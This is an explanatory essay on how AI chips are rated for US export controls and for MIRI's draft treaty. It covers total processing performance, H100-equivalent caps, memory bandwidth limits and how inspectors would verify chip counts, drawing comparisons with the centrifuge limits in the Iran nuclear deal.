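US export rules combine speed and precision in a rating called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the agency that runs American export controls, gives the formula:

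TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the TFLOP/s on the manufacturer's data sheet. For the H100 at 16 bits, the TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it is nearly the same, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, because the speed doubles when the bit length halves. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

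Nvidia also advertises speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. These are usually double the ordinary dense speeds, which the rule uses. Using the sparse figure by mistake would double the chip's rating, a larger error than confusing kilograms of uranium hexafluoride with kilograms of uranium.

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its rated computing power divided by an H100's. The table shows five Nvidia chips in both units, using Nvidia's published speeds.

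| Chip | Generation | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere, 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| H100 | Hopper, 2022 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.00 | 3.35 |
| H200 | Hopper | 989.5 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| H20 | Hopper | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| B200 | Blackwell, 2024 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.28 | 8.0 |

The last column shows memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. Memory bandwidth is not used in calculating TPP.

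Peak ratings for chips are far less contentious than ratings for centrifuges, where serious estimates for the IR-1 differed almost sevenfold. Scher and colleagues put the H100 at 15,824 TPP, and a version of the same treaty, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rounds it to 15,840. Over 100,000 chips, the difference equals about 100 H100s.

But TPP is a theoretical rating, like the ones analysts derived from a centrifuge's rotor. The bureau bases it on the highest speed the manufacturer claims. No large group of chips sustains that speed on real work, and Scher and colleagues call 50% of it "realistic but optimistic".

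### What export rules and treaty drafts count

The United States has rated computers for export control for decades and has had to replace its formula before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure, composite theoretical performance, had not kept up with computer design. It gave cheap systems built from common processors scores comparable to those of specially built machines that mattered more for national security.

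Controls on AI chips began in October 2022 and at first covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions of its fast chips for China that had slower connections. A year after the controls began, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced simpler thresholds.

Under the later thresholds, the strictest controls apply to data centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which includes the A100. They also apply to those with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. Without this test, a manufacturer could avoid the controls by replacing one large chip with several small, fast ones. Less strict controls begin at a TPP of 2,400 with a density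 of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

These thresholds determine which chips need a licence but don't limit how many a country may have. In January 2025 the Biden administration added limits on quantity through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI diffusion rule. Close allies faced few limits, the existing restrictions on China stayed in place, and most other countries received allocations measured in TPP.

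| Allocation | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One country, for the whole of 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Three of the four amounts convert almost exactly into round numbers of H100s, and the fourth is close to 50,000. The drafters probably chose a number of H100s and then converted it, much as the negotiators in 2015 probably settled on 30 cascades before they had the figure of 5,060. But the Iranian limit applied to only one centrifuge model, whereas a country with 790 million TPP could have bought about 22,000 B200s or 158,000 A100s instead of H100s.

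The allocation for an approved company grew eightfold by 2027. The bureau meant to keep these companies about "12 months, or one generation" behind the cluster size that the most advanced AI systems would need. It described the lag in generations but set the limit in TPP, so a company could buy the newest chips as long as it bought fewer of them.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips that went to approved companies did not count towards a country's cap of 790 million, and several such companies could operate in the same country. The rule also required an approved American company to keep at least half of its AI computing power, measured in TPP, in the United States.

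In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule that set these allocations. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct. A copy of the export regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still requires licence applicants to state the total TPP of each item they want to ship.

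In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a different kind of limit on sales to China. It allows officials to consider some exports case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second (TB/s). A B200 exceeds both limits. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post from a data centre company, lists the MI325X at 20,800 TPP and 6 TB/s, just inside both limits.

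The exporter must also show that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. Every chip of one model has the same TPP, so the rule in effect limits the number of chips. If American customers have received 200,000 H200s, China can receive up to 100,000. Each model has its own 50% limit, so China's total computing power could grow with every model that the US government approves.

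The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has proposed a treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this unit and threshold. The United States and China would initially run the agreement, and either could veto changes to its technical definitions.

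Scher and colleagues chose operations a second because their treaty also bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate how long a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would take to reach that amount:

time = total operations / (number of chips × speed × share of peak speed used)

This calculation has the same form as the one for breakout time. Sixteen H100s running at 8 bits and half their peak speed would take two years to complete an illegal training run. The treaty's drafters consider that long enough to make such a run impractical, though they would let the agreement's technical body lower the threshold from sixteen chips, perhaps to eight.

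### 100,000 chips under three limits

Suppose that in 2022 two governments each agree to have no more than 100,000 AI chips, all of them H100s at the time. The total computing power of each government's chips is 100,000 × 15,824, or about 1.58 billion TPP. Two years later the B200 becomes available. The table shows the most computing power that each form of limit would then allow. The last column shows how long a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 8 bits would take with the chips running at half their peak speed.

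| Limit | Chips after one new generation | Total TPP | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s only | 100,000 H100s | 1.58 billion | 117 |
| 100,000 chips of any generation | 100,000 B200s | 3.60 billion | 51 |
| 1.58 billion TPP | 43,955 B200s | 1.58 billion | 117 |

As at Natanz, a limit on the number of machines fails if it ignores the model, while the other two limits work. One generation of chips brings a smaller increase than the sevenfold gain Iran could have made by replacing a plant's IR-1s with IR-6s, but two generations bring almost the same increase. A B200 has 7.2 times the TPP of an A100, and an IR-6 had 7.2 times the capacity of an IR-1 by the ratings of 2016. Nvidia made that improvement in about four years, while Iran took about eight to bring the IR-6 from its first tests into production.

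A ten-year limit on the number of chips, regardless of generation, would therefore become nearly ineffective at limiting computing power. If a new generation arrived every two years and each brought the same 2.28-fold gain, 100,000 of the newest chips would have about 60 times as much computing power at the end of the ten years as at the beginning. The limit could fail even if later gains were smaller.

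The two limits that hold differ in how quickly a government could break out of them. A government that can install 10,000 extra chips a month would take ten months to double its computing power with H100s, but four and a half if it had used its TPP allowance for B200s and had more of them available. Iran's choice between 5,060 IR-1s and 5,060 SWU a year involved the same difference.

Chips are also much easier to start than centrifuges. Reinstalling Iran's stored machines would have taken months, but a data centre needs at most a few hours to switch on idle chips that are already connected. Edelman and Ross's objection to capping only the output of running centrifuges therefore applies even more strongly to chips. A TPP limit has to count every chip a government owns, including idle ones.

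### The H20 and the problem of useful output

A SWU measures only one task, separating isotopes. AI chips do several kinds of tasks, and how two chips compare depends on the task. Nvidia's H20 shows how much the comparison can change from one task to another.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States set new export thresholds in October 2023. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that by its die area of about 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of 2.9, which is too low to trigger the controls that begin at 1,600 TPP. Nvidia reduced the chip's processing speed but left it with more memory bandwidth than the H100.

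TPP is a good guide for training that depends mainly on arithmetic, where an H20 takes 6.7 times as long as an H100. The result can be very different when a chip runs a finished AI system to produce text. The system writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the system's parameters, which are its stored numbers.

A system with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. If a chip handles one conversation at a time, it must read all 70 gigabytes for every token. An H100, at 3.35 TB/s, can do this 48 times a second, and an H20, at 4.0 TB/s, can do it 57 times. Each token also takes about two operations per parameter, and the H20 could do that arithmetic for 2,100 tokens a second. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the H20's speed, and its low TPP makes no difference.

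Operators can reduce the reading per token by handling many conversations together, because one pass through the parameters produces a token for each conversation. In this simplified calculation, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous conversations. Real systems also have to read a record of each conversation from memory, which helps the H20.

One H20 is thus equivalent to 0.15 H100s for heavy arithmetic but up to 1.2 for producing text. Under the limit of 1.58 billion TPP, a government could own about 668,000 H20s, which together would have eight times the memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s. They could serve far more users than the H100s could, or generate far more text for training later systems.

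The United States has already had to correct for this. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The January 2026 rule then set a limit on memory bandwidth in addition to the one on total processing performance (TPP).

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters but argue that operations per second matter more in AI training, which their treaty mainly restricts. They still add a memory test to prevent illicit training spread over several small clusters. A cluster needs monitoring if it exceeds either the computing power of 16 H100s or their total memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Under the computing power test alone, an operator could keep 106 H20s without monitoring. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the memory test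 lowers the limit to 13. The version on the book's website has no memory test and would allow 107.

TPP also leaves out properties other than memory, including the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large system spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave chips idle. Like centrifuges, chips each deliver less in a large group than they do alone. Better software can also raise a cluster's useful output without changing its TPP. If it raises the share of peak speed that the cluster uses from 30% to 50%, useful output rises by two-thirds. The IR-1s at Natanz improved by a similar proportion between 2009 and early 2010.

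Numerical precision complicates the rating further. An H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, but a company that learns to train equally good systems with 8-bit numbers gets almost twice as much done on the same chip. The treaty draft accounts for this in its limit on training runs, where an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Its limit on clusters is set in H100-equivalents and does not change when a company switches to 8-bit training.

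### Checking a total

At Natanz, counting centrifuges was easier than checking their output, but the difference is smaller for chips. An inspector who knows a chip's model can look up its total processing performance (TPP) and multiply by the number of chips, so a limit on computing power takes hardly more work to check than a limit on the number of chips. Under either limit, the difficult part is establishing which chips exist and where they are.

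The treaty draft would give governments 120 days to submit a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in their larger clusters, and require them to update it at least every 90 days. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors use unique identifiers to check that the right chips are present, and count them to make sure none are missing. It also suggests comparing a data centre's actual power use with what the declared chips should need, which could reveal undeclared chips.

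Measuring power use would not reveal every substitution. An H100 uses up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, so 100,000 H100s and 70,000 B200s both need about 70 megawatts, but the B200s would have 59% more computing power. An inspector would have to examine the chips to detect the substitution, just as an inspector at Natanz had to be sure that an IR-1 casing contained an IR-1 rotor.

The proposals treat broken chips differently. Under the diffusion rule, a chip that its owner lost, damaged or sold elsewhere stopped counting towards the allocation. A company with 40,000 H100s that falsely reported 5% of them lost could have bought 2,000 more. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as a working one until the agreement's technical body had certified its destruction. This is closer to the Iran deal's rule on failed centrifuges.

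Manufacturers have a reason to claim high speeds to customers and low ones to export officials. The January 2026 rule therefore requires an independent American laboratory to choose and test a sample from every shipment before the shipment leaves the country. The laboratory confirms the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connections to other chips. Exporters must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. The tests check that a chip matches its description but do not measure how much useful work it does.

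Inspectors could miss chips outside the declared sites under any of the three limits. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be very difficult to find. More powerful chips make hidden clusters harder to detect, because a cluster of a given capacity needs fewer of them. The Princeton group had the same worry about secret enrichment plants with better centrifuges.

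### The case for each unit

Limiting a government to one generation of chips does the most to keep better chips out of use. A government that could run only H100s would have no legitimate reason to stockpile B200s, and its engineers would gain no experience of running them in large numbers. This is an advantage if an agreement is meant to stop progress, as MIRI's draft is.

Continuing to rely on an old chip model would be hard to sustain for long. Iran had enough spare IR-1s to last for decades, but chip manufacturers stop making old models within a few years. Governments would have to stockpile H100s or restart production of an outdated chip. Running H100s would also waste electricity, since a B200 does 59% more computing per watt.

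Chips of the same generation can also differ widely in performance. "Hopper" includes the H20 and the H200, which differ almost sevenfold in TPP. Naming a single model avoids this problem, but there are many more AI chip models than the eight centrifuge models the 2015 deal had to describe. A limit of 100,000 H100s would have to either ban other chips from large clusters, including those made by Google, AMD and Huawei, or set a number for each model.

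Counting chips regardless of generation is useful mainly in an emergency. Governments could use serial numbers to freeze the number of chips before agreeing on how to rate them. Negotiating the ratings might take a few months, and few new chips would arrive in that time. The freeze would need an expiry date, because it would begin to fail once owners started replacing old chips with newer ones.

A cap on total computing power can last longer and treats every manufacturer alike. Owners can replace old chips without increasing the total, and because chip ratings are published, governments would avoid most of the argument that the United States and Iran would have had over the IR-1. This cap is the best of the three options for an agreement meant to last years, provided that it covers memory as well as arithmetic. Used alone, however, it lets the parties keep the newest chips, with which they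 could exceed the limit soonest.

Earlier agreements have used more than one unit at once. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships by displacement, a measure of size, and also named the ships each navy had to scrap.

### A list of named models with agreed ratings

A similar combination for chips would begin with a list of permitted models, each with agreed ratings for computing power and memory bandwidth. A government would add up each rating across all its chips. In the example above, the two totals could not exceed those for 100,000 H100s, which are 1.58 billion TPP and 335,000 TB/s.

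Suppose a government keeps 20,000 H100s and 10,000 H20s and wants to fill the rest of its allowance with B200s. The older chips use 340 million TPP and 107,000 TB/s of bandwidth. The government could add only 28,500 B200s before reaching the bandwidth limit, although the remaining TPP would allow about 34,500. If it wanted only H20s, the bandwidth limit would allow 83,750, compared with 668,000 under the TPP limit alone.

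Chip models not on the list could not be used until the parties had rated them, much as the 2015 deal required approval for new centrifuge prototypes. Governments could therefore still delay a new model, which is the main benefit of naming a generation, and they could admit it later without rewriting the limit.

The parties would then re-rate each model at fixed intervals, based on the work its chips do in practice. If tests showed that a B200 did the work of 2.5 H100s instead of 2.28, the number of B200s allowed under the computing limit would fall from 43,955 to 40,000. The formula should apply at every rating, without the cut-offs at 3.6 and 5 SWU in Iran's long-term plan.

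The results of such tests depend heavily on who runs them. An owner would want a low rating for its chips and could use slow software to get one, just as Iran could have chosen poor settings for its cascades. One remedy is to let the United States and China each supply the software for testing the other's chips, since each would try to get the best performance from them.

Re-rating chips against the H100 would miss software improvements that help every chip equally. If new software made all chips, including the H100, twice as productive, none of the ratings would change. A bomb takes the same amount of uranium-235 from one year to the next, but Scher and colleagues expect a given amount of training to produce more capable AI systems over time. The parties would therefore have to review the total as well as the ratings. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change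 the size of cluster that needs monitoring if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

A government that benefits from an outdated rating could also veto a new one, as Iran could have done in the Joint Commission. An agreement on chips would need a default for such cases, such as the highest rating from either side's tests, so that a government would gain nothing by refusing to agree.
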